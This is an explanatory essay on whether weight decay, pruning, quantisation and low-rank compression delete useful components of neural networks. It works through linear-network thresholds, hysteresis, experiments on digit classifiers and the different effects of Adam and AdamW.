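# Do regularisation and compression remove useful components of neural networks?

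## What do regularisation and compression do, and what makes a component useful?

Regularisation and compression are methods for making a neural network simpler or smaller, and developers of large language models use both. Regularisation acts during training, most often as a penalty on the size of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers compress a trained network by deleting some of its weights or storing them less precisely, so that it needs less memory and runs faster.

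Neither regularisation nor compression requires knowing what a given weight does. The most common penalty depends only on a weight's size, so it pushes weights towards zero regardless of their relevance. *Regularization-based Pruning of Irrelevant Weights in Deep Neural Architectures* (2022) points this out and proposes a more selective rule. Networks trained with such a penalty still work. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) describe a strength of 0.1 as a kind of default for language models. In their runs, values several times higher sometimes gave a better model, and only extreme values such as 10 did heavy damage.

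Regularisation that shrinks weights regardless of what they do still leaves most of a network's function intact, because training also counteracts the shrinkage wherever it makes predictions worse. It is less clear whether this protects every useful component. That depends on how much the component helps, how large its weights must be to help, and whether another part of the network can do the same job.

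### The two forces on a weight

Training is meant to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The gradient contains one slope per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly estimates these slopes from a few examples and moves each weight a small step against its slope.

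An L2 penalty adds a second term, (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights, where λ sets the strength. The slope of that term for a weight w is λw, so one step of gradient descent on the sum becomes

w_new = (1 − ηλ) · w_old − η · g

where g is the slope of the original loss and η, the learning rate, is the step size. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks every weight by the same small fraction, which is why the method also goes by the name of weight decay. (For plain gradient descent the two are the same thing; for Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, they are not.)

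With λ at 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.003% per step. A weight that did not affect the loss would lose half its size in about 23,000 steps and 95% in about 100,000. A weight that does affect the loss stops shrinking when the outward push from the loss gradient equals the decay term, λw.

The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes small and large weights toward zero with equal strength, while the L2 penalty's push weakens as a weight shrinks. L1 therefore reduces small weights much more than L2 does, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes.

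Penalties of this kind began as a guard against overfitting, in which a network fits the accidents of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Their role today is disputed. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser and helps by changing the course of training, for instance by altering the effective learning rate. Weights can also shrink without weakening the function they compute. Many layers feed into a normalisation step, which rescales their output to a standard size. According to *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), decay can keep shrinking the weights in these layers while the network's output hardly changes.

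### Components and circuits

Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can scale or remove as a unit. It may be a single weight or a neuron, which combines several inputs into one activation. In transformers, the design behind current language models, it may also be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention heads and blocks of neurons are convenient to study because each adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream. A researcher can therefore reduce or remove one contribution and leave the others in place, though later parts still receive the changed total and their outputs may change in response.

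A circuit is a larger component, a set of weights and neurons that together carry out one identifiable computation. A standard example is the induction circuit, which uses two attention heads to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Barez and colleagues stress that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so one neuron can be part of more than one circuit, and its usefulness depends on its role in all of them.

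### Pressure during training and cuts afterwards

Compression after training takes three main forms, which Mozaffari (2026) treats as complementary in *Compression Trinity*. Pruning sets chosen weights, neurons or whole layers to zero. Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits, so many slightly different weights end up with the same value. Low-rank approximation replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones, which keeps only some of the independent directions in which the matrix acts. These are called singular directions, and they also count as components. Keeping 64 directions of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix reduces the numbers stored from about 16.8 million to about 524,000.

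The simplest pruning method, which ranks all the weights by size and deletes the smallest, also takes no account of their function. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it as its main method. Engineers also can't tell how much function is lost from the amount of memory saved. Mozaffari found that pruning the language model LLaMA-2-7B to half its size reduced accuracy significantly more than quantising it to a quarter.

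Regularisation and compression have a common origin in information theory. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) measures the length of the message needed to transmit a network's weights together with its remaining errors. If the weights come from a bell curve of fixed width around zero, the part of the message describing them grows with the sum of their squares, so minimising the total length is the same as training with L2 weight decay.

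In practice, a regularisation penalty removes a little at each training step, and the next gradient reflects the effect, so other weights can adjust. Compression after training makes the whole cut at once, and the other weights don't adjust unless someone retrains the network.

In *Skeletonization*, an early pruning study, Mozer and Smolensky trained small networks to pass on one of four inputs, chosen by two further control inputs. Networks built with four hidden neurons failed to learn the task in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and were cut to four one neuron at a time, with retraining after each cut so that the rest could adjust, had no failures in 100 runs. Pressure during training can also change how a network is organised. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared ordinary transformers with ones trained with most weights forced to zero.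 At similar loss, the circuits for simple tasks were about sixteen times smaller in the sparse models.

### Three measures of usefulness

"Useful" can mean several things, and a component can be useful in one sense but not another. A component's total contribution is the rise in loss from removing it and changing nothing else. Its marginal contribution is the fall in loss per small increase in its strength, given the rest of the network. Its efficiency is the amount of useful output it produces for a given size of its weights.

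A made-up network has two components, A and B, with current strengths a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Its loss is 0.8(1 − a)² + 0.5(1 − b)², and each component's strength stands for its useful output.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total contribution | 0.792 | 0.375 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Size of its weights | 6 | 2 |
| Efficiency (strength ÷ size) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

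Deleting A would raise the loss about twice as much as deleting B, so an engineer who had to delete one should delete B. But a small boost to B lowers the loss three times as fast as the same boost to A, because A already provides nearly all the loss reduction it can. Efficiency can change while the total and marginal contributions stay the same. For example, if A's weights had a size of 3 instead of 6, its efficiency would be 0.30, higher than B's, but neither of its contributions would change.

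Mozer and Smolensky found the same reversal in a real network. They defined a neuron's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it, which is its total contribution. Computing this takes a full pass through the training data for every neuron, so they looked for an estimate that needs less computation. They attached an imaginary gate to each neuron, set it to 1, and measured the slope of the error with respect to the gate, which is the neuron's marginal contribution.

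One test of this measure used a network in which one hidden neuron handled a general rule covering fifteen of sixteen cases, and another handled the single exception. With the squared error, the slope was 0.029 for the rule neuron and 0.033 for the exception neuron, which wrongly ranked the exception neuron as more important. This happened because the network already got the fifteen cases almost exactly right, and the squared error is nearly flat close to zero. With the absolute error, which stays steep near zero, the slopes were 1.49 for the rule neuron and 0.17 for the exception neuron.

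The size of a weight was also a poor guide to how much an input mattered. In another of their tests, one input alone determined the answer and the others were only partly correlated with it. Removing the decisive input raised the error by 5.36, while removing a weakly correlated one raised it by only 0.06, even though their weights were 3.15 and 0.83.

Whether total or marginal contribution matters depends on the pressure. Pruning deletes a component, so the damage is its total contribution. Weight decay shrinks a component by a small fraction at a time, and the component's marginal contribution counteracts the shrinking. A is less vulnerable to weight decay than its current marginal contribution suggests, because that contribution grows as A shrinks and would be 0.80 at a strength of 0.5. Efficiency also matters, because weight decay penalises large weights. *Explaining grokking through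 circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines an efficient circuit as one that turns relatively small weights into relatively large logits, the raw scores a network assigns to possible answers. For such a circuit, the loss pushes harder towards larger weights and the decay pulls less hard towards smaller ones.

All three measures need careful interpretation when a component has a duplicate. Suppose two identical components each run at full strength and the task needs only one. Removing either one doesn't change the loss, so each has a total contribution of zero. A small change to either one also has no effect, so their marginal contributions are zero too. But removing both eliminates the function, even though their individual contributions add up to zero.

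Real networks contain such alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, a small early language model, for sets of internal connections that could pick the right name to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found two sets that each did the task perfectly with all other connections switched off. Of the 2,351 connections in the two sets together, only 96 were in both.

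### What can happen to a component

Under any of these pressures, a component may stay at nearly full strength, settle at a reduced strength, or disappear, which in practice includes becoming so weak that deleting it changes nothing. If it disappears, another part of the network may take over its function, in which case tests of behaviour will not show that the component is gone.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three attention heads that contribute heavily to writing the correct name in GPT-2's name-finishing task. The model's margin in favour of that name, originally 2.57, fell by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup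 from an irrelevant component.

The word "backup" may overstate what these components do, however. Earlier studies deleted a key signal outright, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened it gradually in four language models. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded linearly, with no threshold at which they switched on. Most of these 68 had been opposing the signal all along, and their opposition fell away when it was removed. On this account, some of the apparent repair comes from losing that opposition, which doesn't require a spare copy of the function.

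### The early view: decay suppresses what is irrelevant

The classic explanation of why decay does so little harm comes from Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They proved that in a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, decay "suppresses any irrelevant components of the weight vector". A "component" here is a direction in the space of weights, and it is "irrelevant" only if the training inputs never vary along it, so the data can't determine what the weight in that direction should be.

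Their argument splits the weights into independent directions. Let u be the ideal weight along one direction and A the amount by which the training inputs exercise it. Without noise, training with decay settles at

w = u · A / (A + λ)

With λ at 0.1, a direction with A = 10 keeps 99% of its ideal weight, one with A = 0.1 keeps half, and one with A = 0 decays exponentially to zero. Even slight decay eventually removes directions with A = 0, though it barely shrinks those with A = 10. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, obtains the same fraction for a single weight with a bowl-shaped loss, where A is the curvature of the bowl.

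Krogh and Hertz also found that weight decay of the right size limits how far the network fits random errors in its training targets. When they tested decay on NetTalk, a network of about 8,400 weights that learns to pronounce English words, the network made fewer errors on new words. Reed and Marks made a broader claim in their textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999), writing that weights "not essential to the solution decay to zero", whereas the original result covers only directions the data never exercise. Part of that result carries over to more complicated networks. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves that first-layer weights attached to irrelevant inputs shrink exponentially to zero under decay, including in a network with simple non-linear neurons trained on one example at a time.

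The formula never gives zero for relevant directions, where A is above zero, so decay shrinks them without deleting them. But the formula holds for a network in which each direction has its own weight and no direction can replace another. Krogh and Hertz extended it to non-linear networks only in a small neighbourhood of a solution. In a deep network, a function may depend on several weights multiplied together, and other components may be able to perform the same function. The proof therefore doesn't show whether decay only shrinks relevant components in deep networks or can also delete them.

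## When does a penalty shrink a component, and when does it delete it?

In most networks a signal passes through several weight matrices, which changes Krogh and Hertz's result. With two matrices multiplied together, an L2 penalty deletes every component whose signal is weaker than the penalty. With three or more, a component shrinks as the penalty increases, then drops suddenly to zero. A component the network has already learned can also persist at a penalty that would prevent the network from learning it from scratch.

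These results come from linear networks, which have no activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, so the whole network multiplies the input by the product of its matrices. A deep linear network can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it trains differently because the penalty applies to each matrix rather than to their product.

Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that the effect of raising the penalty depends on the network's depth. A single matrix has no threshold at which it becomes zero, a network with two matrices reaches zero continuously, and a network with three or more jumps to zero. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis from networks with one output to networks with any number of inputs and outputs, where each component has its own threshold.

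### One weight matrix

The loss is the average squared error plus β times the sum of all squared weights, where β is the penalty strength, written as λ in the Krogh and Hertz formula. A component is a direction that links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs. Its strength, s, is the number by which the network multiplies the input pattern.

Each direction has an input variance κ, which measures how much the inputs vary along it, and a covariance η, which measures how much the inputs and the correct outputs vary together. If a network predicts house prices from floor area, κ is large when floor areas differ a lot, and η is large when price and floor area rise and fall together by large amounts.

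If the directions are independent, each one adds its own term to the squared error:

κs² − 2ηs + constant

Without a penalty, the component's best strength is η/κ. At this full strength, it lowers the loss by η²/κ compared with having no component.

With one weight matrix the penalty on this direction is βs². The slope of error and penalty together is 2κs − 2η + 2βs, which is zero at

s = η / (κ + β)

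This is the Krogh and Hertz formula with κ in place of A and η/κ as the ideal weight. If η is above zero, s never reaches zero, however large β is. Near s = 0, the error pushes the weight outwards with a slope of 2η, while the penalty's inward pull of 2βs shrinks to zero, so the outward push is stronger once s is small enough.

### Two weight matrices

Now let the strength be a product, s = ab, with one factor in each matrix. The penalty is β(a² + b²). The same product can come from many pairs of factors, and the pair with the smallest penalty has a = b, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)². With equal factors the penalty is 2βs, so the direction's share of the loss becomes

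κs² − 2ηs + 2βs

The lowest point is at

s = (η − β) / κ when β is below η, and s = 0 otherwise.

The penalty is now a multiple of s instead of s², so its downward pull on s stays at 2β as s approaches zero. The upward push from the error there is 2η. If β is at least as large as η, any positive strength increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error, so the component's strength is exactly zero.

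An L1 penalty of 2β|s| on a single weight gives the same formula, so an L2 penalty on two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It sets any signal smaller than a fixed amount to zero and subtracts that amount from the rest.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves this for whole matrices. The network contains a product ABᵀ, and training adds the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The singular values of ABᵀ are the strengths of its independent directions. Their sum is the nuclear norm, so an L1 penalty on the singular values is a penalty on the nuclear norm.

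The proof shows that, for any A and B, the nuclear norm of ABᵀ is at most ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), and that the two are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. This condition is the matrix version of a = b.

The other part shows that training reaches this balance. Let G be the slope of the unpenalised loss with respect to the product. When training converges, the slope of the penalised loss is zero with respect to both matrices, so GB = −λA and GᵀA = −λB. Multiplying the first equation on the left by Aᵀ gives AᵀGB = −λAᵀA. Multiplying the second on the left by Bᵀ and transposing gives AᵀGB = −λBᵀB. The left-hand sides are the same, so AᵀA = BᵀB.

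Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that each local minimum of the loss with an L2 penalty on the factors matches a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, within the ranks that the factors can reach. The proof assumes only that the loss is differentiable, so it also applies to two matrices multiplied together inside a larger nonlinear network. Each attention head in a transformer contains such pairs, and the rank of their products falls as weight decay gets stronger.

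The two penalties also become nearly equal well before training ends. In the limit of very small steps, the gap between them shrinks exponentially, provided the matrices stay bounded. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the prediction on two 5-by-5 matrices whose product had to match five target strengths from 0.2 to 1. As the penalty rose, each strength fell linearly, reaching zero when the penalty equalled that strength's target value. If a single matrix had replaced the product, all five strengths would have stayed above zero at any penalty.

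The strength approaches exactly zero as training continues, but it can do so slowly. Just above the threshold, a small strength decays at a rate of 4(β − η) per unit of training time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If β exceeds η by 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.001, the strength takes about 17,000 steps to halve. At β = η, Ladewig and colleagues show that each matrix's share falls only as one over the square root of time, which is slower than exponential decay. A network can therefore still contain a component that further training would delete.

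### Three or more weight matrices

With n matrices, the smallest penalty for a given product again comes from equal factors. If each matrix contributes a factor σ, the component's total strength is s = σ^n. The penalty itself produces this balance, because any mismatch between neighbouring matrices decays exponentially during training, at a rate proportional to β. Ladewig and colleagues then write each component's share of the loss as

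L(σ) = κσ^(2n) − 2ησ^n + nβσ²

Setting n to 1 or 2 gives the earlier cases. Near zero, the data push σ upwards in proportion to ησ^(n−1), and the penalty pulls it down in proportion to βσ.

| Weight matrices | Push from the data near zero | Pull from the penalty | Result near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η | βσ | The push is always stronger |
| 2 | ησ | βσ | The push is stronger if η is above β |
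| 3 | ησ² | βσ | The pull is always stronger |

With three matrices, a weak component multiplies its signal by three small numbers. Raising one of them slightly hardly changes the output, because the other two are still small. As all three shrink, the benefit of raising any one of them falls faster than the penalty's pull toward zero, so a component that starts close enough to zero decays to zero however useful it would be at full strength. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) had already shown in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* that weight decay can create such bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer (three or more matrices).

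A larger component can still be stable. For the two forces to balance at a strength above zero, β must equal ησ^(n−2) − κσ^(2n−2). As σ grows from zero, this expression rises to a peak and then falls. If β is above the peak, the forces cannot balance anywhere except at zero. The height of the peak is the vanishing threshold:

β_vanish = [n(n−2)^(1−2/n) / (2n−2)^(2−2/n)] · η^(2−2/n) / κ^(1−2/n)

There is also a lower threshold, at which keeping the component and deleting it give the same total loss:

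β_equal = [(n−2)^(1−2/n) / (n−1)^(2−2/n)] · η^(2−2/n) / κ^(1−2/n)

For three matrices the thresholds simplify to

β_vanish ≈ 0.472 · η^(4/3) / κ^(1/3)

β_equal ≈ 0.397 · η^(4/3) / κ^(1/3)

Below β_equal, the network with the lowest total loss has the component, although a network that starts too close to zero may still fail to learn it. Between β_equal and β_vanish, the total loss would be lower without the component, but a network that already has it keeps it, because weakening it slightly would raise the total loss. Above β_vanish, training deletes the component from any starting point.

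The deletion is abrupt because the component's stable strength is still above zero when the penalty β reaches the threshold β_vanish. In a three-matrix network, the strength at that point is a quarter of its unpenalised value, and a slightly larger penalty reduces it to zero.

The range in which a learned component can persist widens with depth. β_vanish is 1.19 times β_equal with three matrices and nearly three times with ten. As the number of matrices grows without limit, β_vanish approaches a quarter of η²/κ, while β_equal falls towards zero. Ziyin and Ueda prove the corresponding result for infinite depth, that any penalty above zero makes the network with no components the best solution.

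The paper's proposed remedy is to penalise a higher power of the weights than the number of matrices, so that the penalty's pull fades faster near zero than the push from the data. In its experiment with three matrices, a fourth-power penalty removed the minimum at zero even when the penalty was very strong. However, zero remained a flat point, and training took a long time to leave it.

### The same penalty at three depths

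Ladewig and colleagues illustrate their theory with three components that have covariances of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. With κ = 1 for each of them and β = 0.4, the formulas give these strengths:

| Network | η = 0.95 | η = 0.55 | η = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| One matrix | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Two matrices | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Three matrices, all components already learned | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
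| Three matrices, starting near zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one matrix, the penalty shrinks every component by the same proportion, about 29%, because they all have the same input variance. With two matrices, it subtracts 0.4 from each component's strength, which deletes the weakest component and removes most of the middle one.

With three matrices, β_vanish is 0.441, 0.213 and 0.095 for the three components, in the order of the table. A penalty of 0.4 is above the values for the two weaker components, so both disappear. For the strongest component, 0.4 lies between β_equal (0.371) and β_vanish (0.441). If the network has already learned this component, its strength settles at 0.41. It then lowers the squared error by 0.61 but adds 0.67 to the penalty, so the total loss would be about 0.05 lower without it. Training doesn't remove it, because the total loss would have to rise before it could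 fall. If the component instead starts with a strength below about 0.11, it decays to zero.

Whether a component survives therefore depends on the penalty's history as well as its current value. If an engineer trains this network without a penalty and then raises β slowly, the strongest component shrinks from 0.95 to 0.24, then vanishes when β passes 0.441. Lowering β back to 0.3 doesn't restore it, even though 0.3 is below β_equal and the total loss would be lower with the component. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

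The size of the starting weights can have the same effect. Ziyin and Ueda trained three-matrix networks from random starting weights with a spread of either 0.3 or 0.01. Networks that started with the larger weights tended to learn something, while those that started with the smaller weights tended to output nothing. Over a wide range of penalties, one of the two starting points led to a worse solution than the other.

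Random noise can eventually undo a deletion. Training estimates slopes from a few examples at a time, and the errors in those estimates move the weights randomly. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on three-matrix linear networks with two components, whose covariances were 0.9 and 0.8. Networks with ordinary random starting weights learned both components in about 10 passes through the data. When a higher penalty had deleted the weaker component and the researchers then lowered the penalty, the component stayed absent for about 5,500 passes before returning abruptly. A network that started with both components missing needed more than 10,000 passes to recover them.

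Across five learning rates, the logarithm of the waiting time rose linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate, so less noise meant an exponentially longer wait. The paper gives two values for the penalty in the main experiment, 0.32 in the text and 0.03 in a caption. β_equal is 0.295 for a covariance of 0.8, so only 0.03 fits the claim that the network with both components was the better solution.

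Ladewig and colleagues show that, when components have equal input variance, hysteresis can leave a network stuck only with its strongest components in place and some of the weaker ones missing. If a stronger component were missing while a weaker one was in place, the weights could rotate gradually from the weaker pattern to the stronger one, which would lower the loss from the start.

### A useful component that the penalty deletes

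A component's total contribution doesn't determine whether the penalty deletes it. For example, a network with two matrices and a penalty of β = 0.1 could have two components, C and D.

| | Component C | Component D |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance κ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Covariance η | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Strength without a penalty (η/κ) | 5 | 0.4 |
| Fall in loss at that strength (η²/κ) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Strength with β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

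C could lower the loss more than 1.5 times as much as D could, but the penalty deletes C and keeps D because C needs a larger weight. C's input varies so little that the network must multiply it by 5 to make full use of it. At that weight, the penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.0, four times the amount by which C reduces the squared error. A smaller weight doesn't help either, because each unit of weight reduces the error by at most 0.1 and adds 0.2 to the penalty.

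D is the more efficient of the two because it needs much smaller weights. At a strength of 0.3, it lowers the squared error by 0.15 out of a possible 0.16 and adds only 0.06 to the penalty.

C's weakness depends as much on the units of its input as on the information in it. If an engineer multiplied that input by ten before training, its variance would become 1 and its covariance 0.5. C could still reduce the loss by at most 0.25, but it would now survive at a strength of 0.4, 80% of its new unpenalised strength, because it could do the same job with smaller weights.

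With a single matrix, the penalty wouldn't delete C, but it would leave C with a strength of only 0.45 out of 5. That is enough to lower the squared error by about 0.04 out of a possible 0.25. So a component can lose most of its usefulness even without a threshold.

Depth changes how much efficiency matters. Both thresholds for three or more matrices are proportional to

(η²/κ)^(1−1/n) · κ^(1/n)

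The term η²/κ is the total contribution at full strength, and its exponent grows with depth while the exponent on κ shrinks. With two matrices the expression reduces to η, so C vanishes at a much lower penalty than D. With three, C vanishes at a penalty of 0.040 and D at 0.139. Only at twelve matrices does the order reverse, with C vanishing at a higher penalty than D because its total contribution is larger. A penalty therefore removes components roughly from the smallest total contribution to the largest in very deep linear networks, but efficiency can override that order in shallow ones.

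### What the formulas assume

The exact thresholds assume a linear network, squared error, hidden layers at least as wide as the input and output, an L2 penalty inside the loss, and gradient descent without noise. For AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, Kobayashi and colleagues found the same resting points only under simplifying assumptions, and with a different effective penalty.

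The most restrictive condition is that the patterns along which the inputs vary must also be the patterns that link inputs to outputs. Ladewig and colleagues call this alignment, and each component has an independent formula only when it holds. Real data seldom satisfy it exactly. Without alignment, changing β rotates the patterns as well as changing their strengths, so a component at one penalty isn't quite the same component at another. In a two-matrix network without alignment, the highest penalty at which the network learns anything is still the largest singular value of the input-output covariance. Ladewig and colleagues expect the same general behaviour in other cases, and earlier simulations with unaligned data support this expectation.

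The formulas also use the values κ and η would have with unlimited data. A finite training set gives only estimates of these values, so the thresholds vary slightly between training sets. Averaging over many training sets turns a sharp threshold into a gradual decline.

### Abrupt losses in nonlinear networks

Practical networks have activation functions, and most evidence about their thresholds comes from small experiments. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function that is almost straight near zero. A network with tiny weights uses only the straight part, so it behaves much like a linear network. As expected, the change at the threshold was continuous with one hidden layer and abrupt with two. They warn that the theory may not apply to ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

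Ladewig and colleagues also tested a tanh network with three weight matrices, and its components appeared in jumps close to those predicted for linear networks. This is weaker support than it looks, because the task used data from bell-curve distributions, for which the best possible predictor is linear.

Sudden changes can also have causes other than depth. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, an early study by Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, analysed networks with S-shaped hidden units while varying the amount of training data. Over a range of data sizes, even a single unit had two stable states, one with very large weights and a high error and one with moderate weights and a low error. Its starting weights determined which state it reached. The researchers attribute this to the unit's output levelling off for large inputs, and the effect doesn't occur in a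 linear unit. In their model, a stronger penalty removed the jump, because the two states merged into one at a decay strength of 0.006 or more.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) ran a harder test in *Geometry of Learning*. They trained a classifier with two hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. As they raised the L2 penalty in steps, the classifier's performance changed suddenly five times. The classifier used cross-entropy, so thresholds of this kind don't depend on squared error.

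Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, identified what such a network loses at each step. Their network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons with another S-shaped activation, the sigmoid. They trained it fully without a penalty, then raised the penalty gradually, retraining the network to convergence after each increase. The error rose slowly between five main jumps. At each jump, the network lost the ability to recognise one or more digits. Three networks that started from different solutions had coinciding error curves.

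This experiment is direct evidence that a penalty can delete useful abilities in a nonlinear network, since recognising a digit lowers the loss. But the penalties were strong, and the researchers raised them until the whole network stopped working. It doesn't show that a penalty chosen for good performance would remove a digit.

Ladewig and colleagues re-examined the weights from these digit experiments. Under strong penalties, all the layers had similar effective ranks (a measure of how many directions a matrix uses), and these ranks jumped together at the points where accuracy fell, as the linear theory predicts. When β was below about 0.02, the ranks of different layers diverged and the singular values no longer appeared suddenly, so Ladewig and colleagues conclude that a linear description fails in that range. In these networks, the formulas therefore work best near the point where the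 penalty destroys everything and worst where the network is most accurate.

Moderate penalties can remove directions without harming predictions. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained nonlinear networks to predict continuous quantities, such as the speed and steering angle of a simulated car. With enough weight decay, the later layers kept little more than the directions that carried information about the targets. In one task, the four targets were repeated measurements of the same running time, and the later layers reduced them to a single direction. With too little decay, the driving networks kept many other directions and still made accurate predictions, so those directions weren't necessary for the task.

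In tests on artificial data, stronger decay still produced layers with few directions, but errors rose on both training and test examples. Rangamani and Unal point to a theorem by Andriopoulos and colleagues about a simplified model that treats the inputs to the last layer as freely adjustable numbers. In that model, the prediction is a product of two penalised matrices, the last layer's weights and its inputs. Once the decay exceeds the size of the target covariance, the best solution sets both matrices to zero.

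## Does the optimiser change which components survive?

The thresholds for deep networks assume plain gradient descent with an L2 penalty in the loss. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a related optimiser, and the way these optimisers rescale gradients changes which neurons stay in use. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model using Adam with an L2 penalty, and 24% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers ended up nearly unused, compared with 0.9% when they used AdamW.

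### Coupled and decoupled decay

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Each step changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, m and √v are equally large, so the weight moves by about η per step whether the gradient is large or small.

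With an L2 penalty, Adam computes both of its running averages from g + λw, the loss gradient plus the decay term. It then divides both terms by the same √v, which makes the decay "coupled". AdamW computes the averages from g alone and subtracts ηλw separately, so its decay is "decoupled".

The difference is largest for a weight with almost no loss gradient. Suppose such a weight has size 0.1, and η and λ are both 0.001. Plain gradient descent would need about 690,000 steps to halve it. Under Adam with L2, the averages contain almost only the decay term, which Adam scales up to a full-size step, so the weight halves in under 100 steps. AdamW would need about 6,900 steps even with λ at 0.1.

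*Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* (Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes, 2020) estimates when weights that do have a gradient stop shrinking. Under coupled decay, they stop when the decay term λw is about as large as the gradient g, whereas under decoupled decay they stop when λw is about 1, because Adam has already rescaled the gradient to roughly that size. Two weights whose gradients steadily push them away from zero, with sizes 0.01 and 0.0001, would therefore end up a hundredfold apart in size under Adam with L2, but about equal under AdamW.

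Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), who introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no L2 strength reproduces decoupled decay in optimisers that rescale different weights' gradients by different amounts. They also analysed a simplified optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its own fixed number s. In that optimiser, decoupled decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty whose strength is proportional to s, so it is stronger for weights with larger gradients.

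AdamW can remove the deletion threshold of the two-matrix network. In that network, the gradient on each factor shrank as the component shrank. AdamW divides the gradient by √v, which shrinks in the same proportion, so the rescaled gradient stays constant while the decay term goes to zero. A small component with a consistent gradient can therefore grow back if its gradient stays well above ε. This argument applies to a component with its own weights, such as a neuron. A singular direction shares its weights with other directions, whose gradients also contribute to √v, so a weak direction can still disappear.

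Bjorck and colleagues tested whether mixing the loss gradient with the decay term causes the harm by training an agent to play Atari games with λ = 0.001. In Breakout, it scored 52 on average without decay, 77 with decoupled decay and 1 with coupled decay. When they still rescaled both the gradient and the decay term but gave the decay term its own running averages, the score recovered to 62. Coupled decay also worked well when they tuned it carefully, scoring 114 at λ = 0.00001, though the suitable strength differed at least tenfold between games. They suggest that AdamW, which uses decoupled decay, is popular because it is easier to tune, and that its best results may be no better than those of coupled decay.

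### Credit relative to decay

Sager and colleagues studied what happens to whole neurons. They trained networks to add two numbers modulo 31, where sums wrap round to 0 after 30. They used 60% of the 961 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the standard training method was Adam with a coupled decay of 0.001. All the networks they compared learned the same method, which represents each number as an angle on a circle. All of them also grokked, meaning they handled new pairs only long after fitting the training pairs.

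A neuron's credit is the size of the gradient that its incoming weights receive. To measure how many neurons a network used, the researchers took the size a of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

effective number of neurons = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective number of neurons is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. The standard network had about 154 effective neurons in its first hidden layer. About 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average size.

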